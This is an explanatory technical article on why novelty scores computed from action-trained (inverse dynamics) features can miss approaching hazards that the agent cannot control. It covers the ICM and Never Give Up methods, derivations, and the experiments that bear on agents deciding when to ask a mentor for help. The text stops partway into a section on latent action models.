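# Why novelty scores built on controllable features miss approaching hazards

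## Novelty scores, controllable features and asking a mentor for help

A novelty score is a number that a learning agent computes to judge how much its present situation differs from those it has already met. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, devised such scores to encourage agents to explore new places. An agent might also use a novelty score to recognize when it is in an unfamiliar situation and should stop to ask a mentor for help. Whether a score designed for exploration works for this purpose depends on its inputs, and some widely used scores are designed to exclude anything the agent's own actions do not change.

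A wheeled robot is driving along a road while a vehicle comes towards it. At each moment the robot receives an observation s, such as the last few camera frames, and picks an action, such as steering, braking or speeding up. The robot's position, heading and speed depend on its actions and make up the controllable part of the state, written c. The uncontrollable (or exogenous) part, written e, changes in the same way whatever the robot does. It includes the clouds, the leaves on the roadside trees and, if its driver ignores the robot, the oncoming vehicle.

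Raw images are hard to compare because two pictures of the same stretch of road can differ in nearly every pixel. The robot therefore uses a neural network to turn each observation into a shorter vector of numbers, called the embedding φ(s) or the features, and computes its novelty score from that vector. One way to do this is to store the embeddings of earlier situations and measure the distance from the current embedding to the nearest stored one. This is called distance-based uncertainty.

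The scene also has a mentor, a supervisor who shows the robot which action to take when it asks. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proposed this arrangement in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* for settings where some errors are irreparable. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They assume local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help when the current situation's distance from earlier ones exceeds a query threshold.

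### Why designers wanted to ignore the uncontrollable

In many tasks rewards are so rare that an agent may need hundreds of correct steps to reach the first one. A common remedy is to add a bonus for reaching situations that are unfamiliar or that the agent predicts badly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) illustrate a well-known weakness of both bonuses with an example they credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent watching white noise on a television keeps earning the bonus, because every image is new and the agent can never learn to predict the next pixel.

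In their own, milder example, an agent watches the leaves of a tree move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model and the position of each leaf is even harder to predict, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't matter to it. Agents that count how often they have visited each state have the same problem. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, still describes novelty and prediction error as prone to "noise-staring".

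*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a city busy with pedestrians and vehicles. The agent could pass through many different states, and collect a large total bonus, without taking any action. A robot parked at the kerb would receive some bonus for every car that went by. This is useless as exploration because the robot learns nothing about where it could go or what it could do.

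Both groups addressed this by training the embedding together with an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts which action the agent took from the observations before and after the action. A passing cloud doesn't help predict whether the robot steered left, so this training doesn't push the embedding to encode clouds. A novelty score computed on such features is a controllability-based novelty score.

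The two scores differ in their last step. Pathak and colleagues add a forward dynamics model, which predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and use its error as the bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues store the features of every observation in the current episode, call these features "controllable states", and give a large bonus when the current features are far from their nearest neighbours in that memory.

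Action-trained features worked for exploration. Pathak and colleagues tested them in a three-dimensional navigation game where the only reward lay 270 steps away, and replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent using these features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a grid maze in which each piece of wall randomly takes one of five colours at every time step. Their agent explored these mazes by following each branch to its end and then backtracking. When they replaced the learned embedding with an untrained, random one, the agent could find a stream of seemingly new states just by stepping back and forth between two cells. Their full method also averaged 8,400 points on the Atari game *Pitfall!*, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero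 without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conceded that controllable states may be the wrong signal in some environments, such as those where an action's consequences take more than two consecutive steps to appear. Their concern was about effects of the agent's own actions that the features miss. An agent can safely ignore a patch of white noise or a flickering wall colour, but not an oncoming vehicle.

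### Three kinds of things in an observation

Pathak and colleagues were aware of the difference. They sorted everything that can change an agent's observations into three kinds:

1. Things the agent can control. For the robot these are its own position, heading and speed.
2. Things the agent cannot control but that can affect it. Their example is a vehicle driven by another agent.
3. Things that the agent cannot control and that do not affect it, such as the moving leaves.

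They wrote that a good feature space should model whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, and should be unaffected by everything else. This goal divides the uncontrollable part e in two. The robot's steering affects neither the vehicle nor the leaves, but the vehicle belongs in the features because it can affect the robot, while the leaves can be left out.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, put the same division into mathematical form. Split e into a part w, which bears on what happens to the agent, and a part d, which does not. With a for the action and t for the time step, the probability of the next state then breaks up into three factors:

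p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(cₜ₊₁ | cₜ, wₜ, aₜ) · p(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ) · p(dₜ₊₁ | dₜ)

The action a appears only in the first factor, so neither w nor d is controllable. But w also appears in that factor, because where the robot ends up depends on its steering and on whether a vehicle occupies the spot it is steering into. Bastankhah and colleagues call w uncontrollable but control-relevant. (They write y for c and use e only for the irrelevant part.) Nothing in the formula links d to the robot.

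The road scene is a simplification. In the definition's second factor, the vehicle's next position depends on its present position and not on anything the robot does. That condition fails if the driver brakes or swerves on seeing the robot, and it also fails when the two collide.

It is hard to keep w in the features and d out of them when the network's training signal consists of the agent's own actions, because nobody labels the vehicle as dangerous or the leaves as harmless. Pathak and colleagues describe what the network leaves out in two different ways. In their introduction, they write that it has no incentive to represent factors that "do not affect the agent itself", which would keep the vehicle in the features. When they set out the method, they describe the omitted factors as those "not influenced by the agent's actions", which leaves out both the vehicle and the leaves.

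Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues took the narrower view from the start. They wanted a representation of state that ignores whatever the agent's actions do not influence, and they gave city traffic as an example of what to ignore. Pathak and colleagues had listed a car among the things worth modelling, yet both groups relied on the same method, training a network to recognise the agent's own actions. They cannot both be right about whether this training keeps an oncoming vehicle in the features or discards it along with the leaves.

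### A second use for the score

For an exploring agent, it matters only moderately whether the features include the vehicle. If they don't, the agent misses a bonus for noticing it, and in a video game the worst outcome is a lost life. Neither group proposed its score as an alarm. Using one to decide when to call a mentor changes the consequences of a mistake, because a robot that relies on the score to summon help may drive on without asking if its features lack the vehicle.

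Using an exploration score to decide when to ask for help is a short step, and it has a precedent. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) used random network distillation, an exploration score, to time a student agent's requests for advice from a teacher. The score is one network's error in predicting the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and it shrinks for the kinds of states on which the first network has trained. Ilhan and colleagues trained the first network only on states where the teacher had already given advice. They aimed to speed up learning in small games with a limited budget of advice, where no irreparable harm was at stake. Their score did not use an inverse dynamics model, so their work does not test a controllability-based score.

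The mentor scheme does not specify how to encode the agent's situation, and a controllability-based score would fit that gap. Plaut and colleagues allow any encoding, provided the agent can compute the distance to the nearest relevant situation in which it has already asked. They acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar states is "far from trivial". *Never Give Up* already provides most of a solution, with a trained embedding, a memory of past features and a nearest-neighbour lookup. The main change would be to the memory, which starts empty in every episode in the original method.

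Ignoring features the agent can't control is also attractive when the agent can ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues want the rate of queries to fall towards zero as the agent gains experience, and a robot that called its mentor whenever leaves moved would ask far too often. The filter that keeps an exploring agent from staring at a television would also prevent many of these pointless calls, so a designer might adopt it without checking what else it removes.

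How well the parts work for exploration doesn't show how well such a combination would work. The experiments with white noise and coloured walls measured exploration in the presence of distractors, which vary in the observation but have no bearing on the task. These experiments included no mentor and no approaching hazard, so any conclusion about an agent failing to ask for help has to come from other experiments or from an argument about how the features and the distance behave.

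In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the far right wall, then played levels where the coin could be elsewhere. It asked an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. The help improved its results, but it asked mostly at the wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the actual departure from its training. The signal was the agent's uncertainty over its actions, so the result does not carry over directly to novelty scores. It does show that an agent can benefit from asking for help and still ask at the wrong moment, and when a vehicle is approaching, the agent may not have another chance to ask.

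### Inverse dynamics training in 2026

The technique is still in use nine years after Pathak and colleagues' work, partly for its original purpose. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies E3B, an exploration bonus that scores how unusual an observation is within the current episode, using features trained with an inverse dynamics model. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) used both E3B and Pathak and colleagues' method as baselines for a new exploration bonus. Both baselines' success rates fell to near zero in three grid-world tasks with an added "noisy TV". The noise in that test depends on the agent's actions, so a filter that removes what the agent can't control has no clear basis for removing it.

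*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same training to language models that act as agents in text environments. Besides learning from rewards, the model is trained to predict the next observation and to infer which action led from one observation to the next. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding both objectives raised the success rate from 72.8% to 77.4% on simulated household tasks and from 56.8% to 67.0% in a simulated online shop. Without the action-inference objective, the rates were 73.5% and 64.5%. The paper cites Pathak and colleagues for the idea that such training directs a representation towards what the agent can control. The system has no novelty score and no mentor, so it shows only that the training method is still in use.

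Inverse dynamics training is also used in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will develop. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses it to sort features into a controllable and an uncontrollable group. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use it to make a model focus on what the agent controls. They note that this may discard information needed for tasks that depend on other aspects of the environment, but consider this "a feature rather than a bug".

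## Why training on the agent's own actions can drop a hazard

Pathak and colleagues' exploration system, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, consists of an inverse dynamics model, a forward dynamics model and an encoder that computes the features. Whether the features retain information about an oncoming vehicle depends on the errors these networks are trained to reduce.

### One step through the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

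The robot's observation s is the current camera frame and the three before it, each shrunk to 42 by 42 grey pixels. The encoder turns these 7,056 numbers into a vector φ(s) of 288 features. The robot then takes an action a and receives the next observation s′, which the encoder turns into φ(s′).

The inverse dynamics model takes φ(s) and φ(s′) as input and assigns a probability to each action the agent could have taken between the two states. Pathak and colleagues' navigation game had four actions: move forward, move left, move right and do nothing. The inverse loss L_I, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the agent took. The loss is 0 if the model gave that action a probability of 1, and ln 4, about 1.39 nats, if it gave all four actions the same probability.

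Write φ̂(s′) for the next features as the forward dynamics model predicts them. The forward loss is half the squared distance between this prediction and the features that the encoder then computes:

L_F = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Training minimises a weighted sum:

−λ·E[Σ r] + (1 − β)·L_I + β·L_F

The first term trains the policy, a separate network that learns to pick actions that maximize the reward r. The other two terms train the module. Pathak and colleagues set β to 0.2, so the inverse loss has four times the weight of the forward loss.

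The exploration bonus is the forward model's error again, scaled by a positive constant η:

(η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

A surprise therefore adds to the bonus only if it changes the features. If a vehicle comes round a corner and φ(s′) is the same as it would have been on an empty road, the bonus is the same too. The score in *Never Give Up* has the same limitation, because it also depends only on the encoder's output.

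### Why the vehicle's own motion cancels out

The inverse model has to infer an action from the situations before and after it. Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer. Write c and e for the controllable and uncontrollable parts of the state before the action, and c′ and e′ for the same parts afterwards. Suppose that the two parts evolve separately. The robot's position changes with probability T(c′ | c, a), which depends on the action, and the vehicle's position changes with probability Tₑ(e′ | e), which does not. The policy picks action a with probability π(a | c, e). Then

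P(a | c, e, c′, e′) = π(a | c, e) · T(c′ | c, a) · Tₑ(e′ | e) / Σ_b π(b | c, e) · T(c′ | c, b) · Tₑ(e′ | e)

where the sum runs over every action b that the robot might have taken. The factor Tₑ(e′ | e) contains no action, so it is the same in every term and cancels:

P(a | c, e, c′, e′) ∝ π(a | c, e) · T(c′ | c, a)

A made-up example illustrates the cancellation. The robot chooses with equal probability between steering left, steering right, driving straight on and braking, and ends up slightly to the left. Steering left leads to that position with probability 0.8. Driving straight on leads there with probability 0.2, because the road slopes, and the other two actions never do. Suppose the vehicle had a 30% chance of making the move it made. The product for steering left is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the product for driving straight on is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.015, so the probability that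 the robot steered left is 0.06/0.075, or 80%. If the vehicle had instead made a wild swerve with a 1% chance, the products would be 0.002 and 0.0005, and the probability that the robot steered left would still be 80%.

After the cancellation, e remains only in the policy term π(a | c, e), and in two common situations it still makes no difference to the prediction. In the first, the policy ignores e, as when a robot chooses its actions at random. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) prove this case in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, using essentially the cancellation above. In the second, c and c′ already reveal the action. If only steering left could have brought the robot from c to c′, then T(c′ | c, a) is zero for every other action, so the action must have been "left", however the policy chose it. In both situations, a network given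 only c and c′ predicts the action as well as one that is also given the vehicle.

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced the formal model behind this proof. Its example is an agent walking past a pond, where the agent can't control the ducks, ripples and changing sunlight. The paper lists the Intrinsic Curiosity Module among the methods whose features can leave out everything irrelevant to predicting the action, "which includes all exogenous/uncontrollable information".

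Unlike a duck, a vehicle can hit the robot, so it isn't exogenous under either group's definition, which requires that the exogenous part never affect what the agent controls. Lamb and colleagues, for example, count an obstacle blocking a robot arm as part of the state worth keeping. But the cancellation in the proof works one transition at a time, and it needs only that the vehicle has no effect on the robot's movement during that transition. When the vehicle is 30 metres away, steering left takes the robot to the same place as it would on an empty road. The result therefore holds for every transition up to the moment of contact, which covers the whole period when a call to the mentor could help.

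Until the vehicle reaches the robot, the inverse loss does not reward the features for representing it. The features can therefore omit whatever the agent's actions do not influence, including things that may later affect the agent. Pathak and colleagues describe the omitted factors in two ways, and the accurate description is the one based on what the agent's actions influence.

### The robot can still get out of the way

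The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes what an inverse model filters out as visual noise "irrelevant to the agent's decisions", such as moving clouds and flickering backgrounds. This description fits clouds, but an oncoming vehicle is relevant to a robot's decisions even though the robot cannot control the vehicle's path. The robot can prevent a collision by braking or pulling onto the verge, and a mentor could show it which to do.

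The features can still leave out the vehicle, even though the gap between it and the robot depends partly on what the robot does. The gap changes when either one moves, but only the robot's movement carries information about its action. The inverse model can infer that movement more cleanly from the kerb and the road markings, and once it has those, the gap adds no further information about the action.

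*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) acknowledges that features trained on the agent's own actions may miss uncontrollable things that matter for reward, such as the location of a goal that the agent cannot move. Its remedy is to let the features change while the agent learns from the task's rewards. This works for a goal that the agent sometimes reaches, but it helps much less with a hazard that has never struck, because that hazard has not yet affected the agent's rewards.

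In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that features carrying as much information as possible about the agent's actions are not always enough to represent the best policy. Their counterexample is a small environment in which two states call for different actions. Features that merge the two states still identify the action behind every transition, so they score as high as possible on the training objective, but an agent planning with them collects only half the available reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfectly trained models, so the failure comes from the objective itself, and more training would not fix it. They also give the example of a car waiting at a stoplight. The car doesn't control the colour of the light, so the features may leave it out, and the car may then drive through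 on red.

They also showed that training the features to predict the current reward as well doesn't fix this. In the counterexample, the two merged states have the same reward but differ in what happens next. An approaching vehicle fits this pattern, because three seconds before a crash the robot's reward is the same as on an empty road. Features that merge the two situations would therefore predict the reward perfectly.

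### What pushes the vehicle out

The argument so far shows only that the encoder may drop the vehicle. Likewise, under Rakelly and colleagues' theorem, some of the best-scoring features are inadequate, but others may be fine. Keeping the vehicle does not raise the inverse loss. Lamb and colleagues point out that an encoder with no limits could copy the whole observation and still allow the best possible prediction of the action. Something other than the inverse loss therefore has to remove the vehicle. The candidates are the forward loss, a limit on the encoder's capacity, and regularisation (penalties that favour simpler networks).

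The forward loss penalizes unpredictable features. Ivashkov and colleagues explain that their model ignores a randomly moving object because encoding it would raise the forward loss without lowering the inverse loss. If a feature flips between +1 and −1 at random, the best prediction is 0, so the feature adds ½ to the forward loss at every step. With β at 0.2, this adds 0.1 to the total loss. The encoder can eliminate this added loss by holding the feature constant, or cut it a hundredfold by shrinking the feature to a tenth of its size. A shrunken feature still contains the vehicle in principle, but it contributes very little to the distance between embeddings.

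This pressure may not exist in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. In Pathak and colleagues' formula, training minimises the combined loss over all the module's parameters, including the encoder's, so the forward loss should shape the features. But Ivashkov and colleagues say that the encoder learns from the inverse loss alone and the forward loss trains only the forward model. If they are right, the forward model's errors in predicting a vehicle do not affect the encoder. *Never Give Up* trains its embedding without a forward model, so the pressure would be absent there too.

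Capacity then matters more, and Lamb and colleagues limit it deliberately. Among the encoders that achieve the lowest inverse loss, they look for the one with the fewest distinct outputs. They prove that, for their version of the inverse loss, this encoder keeps only the controllable state. In practice, they approximate it with a bottleneck that maps each observation to one of a limited set of codes. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module has no such bottleneck, and its feature vector of 288 numbers has plenty of room for a vehicle's position.

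*Never Give Up* suggests that training on the inverse loss alone can still suppress much irrelevant variation. Its trained embedding kept changes in the maze's wall colours from being counted as new states. A likely reason is that a small network with limited data predicts actions better when its input doesn't change with irrelevant details such as wall colour. However, those colours were random at every step and covered the maze. A single vehicle in an otherwise ordinary street interferes far less with predicting the robot's actions, so training should put less pressure on the embedding to ignore it.

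The forward model can learn to predict the position of a vehicle that keeps its lane and speed, so including the vehicle in the features raises the forward loss very little. Including it also doesn't lower the inverse loss. The features therefore don't need the vehicle, and whether they keep it depends on incidental factors such as the network's starting weights and the strength of any regularisation.

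Being predictable does little to keep something in the learned features. Ivashkov and colleagues trained a version of their model without the inverse loss on images of a single dot. The action specified every move of the dot, so its position was perfectly predictable, but the encoder still gave every image practically the same features, since constant features are the easiest to predict. Results in more complex environments were mixed. A small network that tried to recover the agent's position from the features explained 99% of the variance in a two-room task, but only 43% in a block-pushing task. These results concern things the agent controlled, in models trained without an inverse loss. They suggest that when only the forward loss acts on something predictable, the features may keep or lose it depending on the environment.

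Features trained with the single-step inverse loss can even omit things that the agent controls. Lamb and colleagues describe six states arranged in a ring, in which one action moves the agent forwards and the other moves it backwards. Suppose the features merge each state with the one opposite, leaving three values instead of six. The action can still be inferred from every step, so the inverse loss is zero, but the agent can no longer tell which half of the ring it is in. On a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, a one-step inverse model likewise merged the three positions of the middle row, as the theory had predicted. Since this loss doesn't guarantee that the features keep the agent's own position, it doesn't guarantee that they keep a vehicle's either.

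### When the vehicle stays in the features

The derivation depends on the assumptions that the vehicle does not affect the robot's movement, that either the policy ignores the vehicle or the action is obvious without it, and that the network can get the robot's own state without using information about the vehicle. Any of these assumptions can fail, and that information then helps the network predict the action.

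The first assumption fails when the robot makes contact with a hazard. Suppose the robot drives forward into a stopped vehicle and stays where it is. Its positions before and after look the same as if it had braked, so the inverse model needs information about the obstacle to tell the two cases apart. In the formula, T(c′ | c, a) becomes T(c′ | c, e, a), and e no longer drops out. A vehicle that shoves the robot sideways has a similar effect, because the movement looks like steering.

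Lamb and colleagues define the state worth keeping to include whatever can affect the things the agent controls, and whatever affects those causes in turn. If a vehicle can block the robot and a traffic light governs the vehicle, both belong in the state, though the robot controls neither. But their training method provably meets this definition only under certain assumptions. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps. They note that this rules out unsafe environments and irreversible changes, such as damage to the robot. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that a collision would disable.

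When the training objective covers only one step ahead, contact gives the encoder a reason to represent a vehicle only if the vehicle is touching the robot or about to touch it. A pattern detector that responds to a vehicle filling the frame might also respond weakly to a smaller, more distant one, but the loss doesn't require it to.

The second assumption fails when the policy responds to the vehicle. This can happen in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, because the policy has its own image-processing layers and may learn to brake for traffic even if the module's features omit it. The vehicle's presence then helps predict the action. Suppose that on a wet road braking and coasting have the same visible effect over one step, and that the robot brakes 90% of the time when a vehicle is near and 10% of the time when none is. If vehicles are near half the time, an inverse model without the vehicle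 in its features can only assign even odds to the two actions, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Including the vehicle lowers the loss to 0.33 nats. On a dry road, braking visibly slows the robot, so the inverse model can identify the action without the vehicle, and the same policy would not lead the encoder to keep it.

Ivashkov and colleagues list this effect among the limitations of their method, because a policy's habits can make an uncontrollable object predictive of its actions. In a related result, Efroni and colleagues show that c and e stay statistically independent if the policy ignores e, but can become dependent if it responds to e. For example, a robot that pulls onto the verge whenever a vehicle passes will have features that record that it is on the verge. These features indicate that a vehicle may be near without representing the vehicle, but they do so only after the robot has reacted,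 which is too late to serve as an alarm.

The data used to train an encoder often lack any such reaction. Early in training an agent acts more or less at random, and Rakelly and colleagues used random actions to collect the data for their main experiments. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports that training an inverse model on random actions failed to preserve a relevant but uncontrollable feature, and concludes that an "informative policy" would be needed. A mentor's demonstrations could provide such a policy, because a competent driver responds to traffic. But the robot collects demonstrations by asking for them, and a vehicle missing from its features won't prompt it to ask. A designer could avoid this problem by training the encoder on recorded demonstrations beforehand. This would still help only where the robot's own movement doesn't fully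 reveal which action was taken.

The third assumption fails when the vehicle is the only landmark. The camera moves with the robot, so the robot has to infer its own motion from how the picture changes. On an ordinary street it can use kerbs, trees and buildings, but in thick fog the vehicle's outline may be the only thing visible. Steering left moves the outline to the right in the picture, and the inverse model then has to use the outline to recognise the action.

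Even here the features may keep the wrong information about the vehicle. The inverse model can recognise a turn from the outline's direction, without its distance. The outline grows when the robot drives forward, but it also grows when the vehicle approaches a robot that is standing still. With no other landmark in view, the growth reflects the combined speed of the two, so the features may well encode the vehicle's approach as the robot's own forward motion.

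### How little a rare collision teaches

Of the three exceptions, contact seems the most promising for safety, since it ties the vehicle to the harm it can do. The trouble is how seldom it happens. Suppose that the robot has four actions and touches a vehicle in 1 of every 10,000 transitions, and that in all the others the vehicle adds nothing to the prediction of the action. Suppose also that, without the vehicle in its features, the inverse model gives all four actions equal probability whenever contact occurs. Its loss on those transitions is ln 4, about 1.386 nats. Adding the vehicle could at best bring this down to zero. Averaged over all transitions, the gain is at most

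1.386 / 10,000 ≈ 0.00014 nats

The assumption of equal probabilities understates the inverse model's loss on collisions. A robot that has driven into something looks like one that has braked, so a model trained almost entirely on transitions without contact will assign a high probability to braking. If it gives the true action a probability of only 1 in 10,000, its loss on that transition is about 9.2 nats. The average gain from representing the vehicle then rises, but only to roughly 0.0009 nats per transition, while representing the robot's own movement can reduce the loss by close to 1.386 nats on every transition.

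The gain is also hard to learn from because it comes only from rare contacts. Networks train on small batches of transitions, and with the batch size of 256 that Ivashkov and colleagues used in their planning experiments, only about one batch in 39 would contain a contact. At the same rate, each of the 50,000-transition data sets in Rakelly and colleagues' experiments would contain about five. If the forward loss also reaches the encoder, even a slight difficulty in predicting the vehicle could outweigh the gain from these few transitions.

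The problem gets worse as the robot learns to avoid collisions, because it then produces fewer examples of them. A mentor who steps in before a crash removes the remaining ones. If a kind of hazard has never touched the robot, contact provides no training signal for it. The inverse loss also does not measure how serious an event is, so a crash that destroys the robot counts as one transition, the same as a step along an empty road. To compensate, designers would have to deliberately collect collisions in a simulator or give them extra weight in training.

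### A single frame contains no closing speed

An encoder may keep the vehicle's position but omit its velocity, which helps determine how urgent the hazard is. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder cannot capture velocities because it processes one frame at a time. In a single frame, a vehicle 30 metres ahead looks the same whether it is parked, approaching at 5 metres per second or approaching at 15, so the features would have to be the same in all three cases. If the robot is standing still, the time to collision is 6 seconds at the lower speed and 2 seconds at the higher one, and there will be no collision if the vehicle is parked.

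This also removes some of the protection that a predictable vehicle might have had against being dropped. Without the vehicle's speed, the forward model cannot predict where even the steadiest vehicle will be in the next frame, so including its position raises the forward loss. Stacking frames, as Pathak and colleagues did with four, provides the vehicle's speed relative to the robot through the changes in its size and position between frames. The encoder could compute the closing speed from those changes, but doing so would not lower the inverse loss.

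## What experiments show about objects the agent cannot control

Features trained on the agent's own actions can in theory omit an oncoming vehicle, but they don't have to. Researchers can check what a trained encoder has kept by freezing it and training a second network, called a probe or decoder, to recover something from the features, such as an object's position. If the probe does no better than guessing, the features have probably lost the object. The largest early study used a less direct check, measuring how well an agent performed with the features.

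### Game scores in 54 environments

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents' only reward was a forward dynamics model's error in predicting the next features, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The study compared four sources of features: raw pixels, a network with fixed random weights, a network trained to compress and rebuild the image, and an encoder trained with an inverse dynamics model.

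Before running the comparison, the group rated whether each kind of feature was "sufficient", meaning that it contained all the important information. Pixels and the compressing network got a "yes". Inverse dynamics features got a "maybe", because they might not represent important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The group wrote down this concern a year after Pathak and colleagues' work.

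Agents using inverse dynamics features nevertheless collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, against 70% for agents using random features. In a direct comparison, inverse dynamics features beat random ones in 55% of the games, or about 26 out of 48. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. Inverse dynamics features had a clearer advantage in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the agent's training carried over from a daytime level to a night-time one with different colours, which did not happen with random features.

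These scores do not show that the features contain the enemies and missiles in the games. As in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the policy receives the pixels separately, so an agent can learn to dodge a missile that the features omit. An alarm that measures distances between features would have only the features as input.

The agents also had an unusual reason to stay alive, because Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death became "just another transition". Dying sent the agent back to the start, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it earned little bonus there and learned to avoid dying. Features that record only the agent's own position could be enough to teach this, since they would register the jump back to the start. An agent can also lose lives repeatedly to one kind of enemy and still score well on average, whereas a robot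 may not survive the first hazard it fails to detect.

### A paddle that has to catch falling fruit

Rakelly and colleagues tested the features more directly with *catcher*, a game in which the player moves a paddle left or right to catch fruit falling from the top of the screen. Catching the fruit earns a positive reward, missing it earns a negative one, and the episode then ends. The features need to represent the fruit as they would a hazard, because it approaches along a path that the paddle's movements don't change, and the agent has to be in the right place when it arrives.

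They recorded 50,000 transitions with random actions and trained separate encoders on them with different objectives, one of which was to predict the action. They then froze each encoder, trained a policy on its features and trained a decoder to recover the fruit's position. Unlike Burda and colleagues' agents, this policy received only the features as input.

With the action-trained encoder, the policy learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return, and the decoder made large errors in locating the fruit. An encoder trained to make the next features predictable from the current features and the action retained information about the fruit, which is consistent with a proof in the same paper. The policy that used this encoder performed well.

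The gap widened when the group replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at random at every step. The researchers suggest that an encoder with no incentive to represent the fruit may represent some of the background instead. That would defeat the purpose of using action-trained features to filter out distractors, because the circles are distractors and the fruit is the only thing outside the agent's control that matters. Circles that bounced around the screen, and so moved more predictably, gave similar results.

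In another variation, the training data came from the best available policy, which moves the paddle towards the fruit. The action-trained encoder still failed to support a good policy, even though the fruit's position was a clue to the action. This is probably because the paddle's movement already reveals the action, so the fruit adds nothing. Similarly, if a car slows on a dry road, its change in speed is enough to show that the driver braked, without information about the vehicle ahead.

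The experiment's design limits how far the result applies to existing novelty scores. To stop the action-trained encoder from copying the whole image, Rakelly and colleagues penalised it for the amount of information it kept, and raised the penalty as far as they could without making its action predictions worse. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module and *Never Give Up* have no such penalty, so their encoders might have kept more information about the fruit.

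### The counterexample behind the fruit game

The game illustrates the paper's Proposition 3, which proves that predicting actions is not always enough for good control. In the two-state counterexample, action a₀ leads to a reward from state s₀, and action a₁ leads to one from state s₁. Each next state can follow from only one action, so it identifies the action even if the features merge s₀ and s₁. An agent that plans with the merged features has to act the same way in both states and is right in only one, so its return is 0.5 instead of 1.0.

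In *catcher*, s₀ and s₁ could be two screens with the paddle in the middle, one with the fruit falling on the left and the other with it falling on the right. Moving left shifts the paddle the same way on both screens, so an inverse model can infer the action without representing the fruit. But moving left catches the fruit only when it is falling on the left.

Training the features to predict the current reward as well does not repair the counterexample, and it would not help in the game either. No reward arrives until the fruit has fallen all the way, so the encoder would learn to recognise a catch or a miss, but the training objective would not require it to represent fruit still halfway down.

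### Dots and a triangle

The 2026 experiments show more precisely how the choice of actions affects the features. To test their Sensorimotor World Models, Ivashkov and colleagues drew coloured dots on a white 64-by-64-pixel canvas. Some dots moved according to the action and others moved at random. The encoder had 64 features available, and the group counted how many independent directions in that space varied significantly.

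| Dots on the canvas | Controllable dimensions | Significant feature dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Two, moved separately | 4 | 4 |
| Two, always moved together | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled, one random | 2 | 2 |
| Two moved separately, one pair moved together, one random | 6 | 6 |

The third row matters most. Describing the positions of two dots takes four numbers, but the features varied in only two directions and did not represent the random dot. The encoder had plenty of unused capacity, so limited capacity does not explain the loss.

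The random dot was a pure distractor and unusually easy to discard. It could jump up to 16 pixels in each direction at every step, so the forward model could not predict it. The dots also never touched, because the group excluded any transition that began or ended with two of them too close together. The test therefore left out a predictable course and contact with the agent, two of the conditions that might keep a vehicle in the features.

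A second test kept the images the same and changed only how much of the motion the agent controlled. A triangle moved about the canvas and turned. In one version the action specified both movement and rotation, in another it specified movement while the rotation was random, and in the last there were no actions. After training, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a decoder to redraw the image from the features. With full control, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. With control over movement alone, it drew a round blur in the right place, the average of all the directions the triangle might have been pointing. With no actions, it drew the same faint smear every time.

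The triangle's direction was equally visible in all three versions, but the features did not capture it when the agent had no control over it. Again, the uncontrolled part was random and harmless. Ivashkov and colleagues see such losses as desirable, which makes sense for their purpose of planning how to reach goals the agent can bring about. But a system that has to notice what others are about to do to the agent needs some of the information this training removes.

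The filter can also remove objects the agent does control. *CF-JEPA* reports tests with coloured rectangles sliding along the edge of the image, and in one robot-arm task the same kind of model encoded neither the rectangles nor the arm.

### Learning actions from video

Latent action models learn from videos with no record of the actions taken. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, the latent action, and another uses the code to predict the next frame. Researchers hope the code will match what the agent did.

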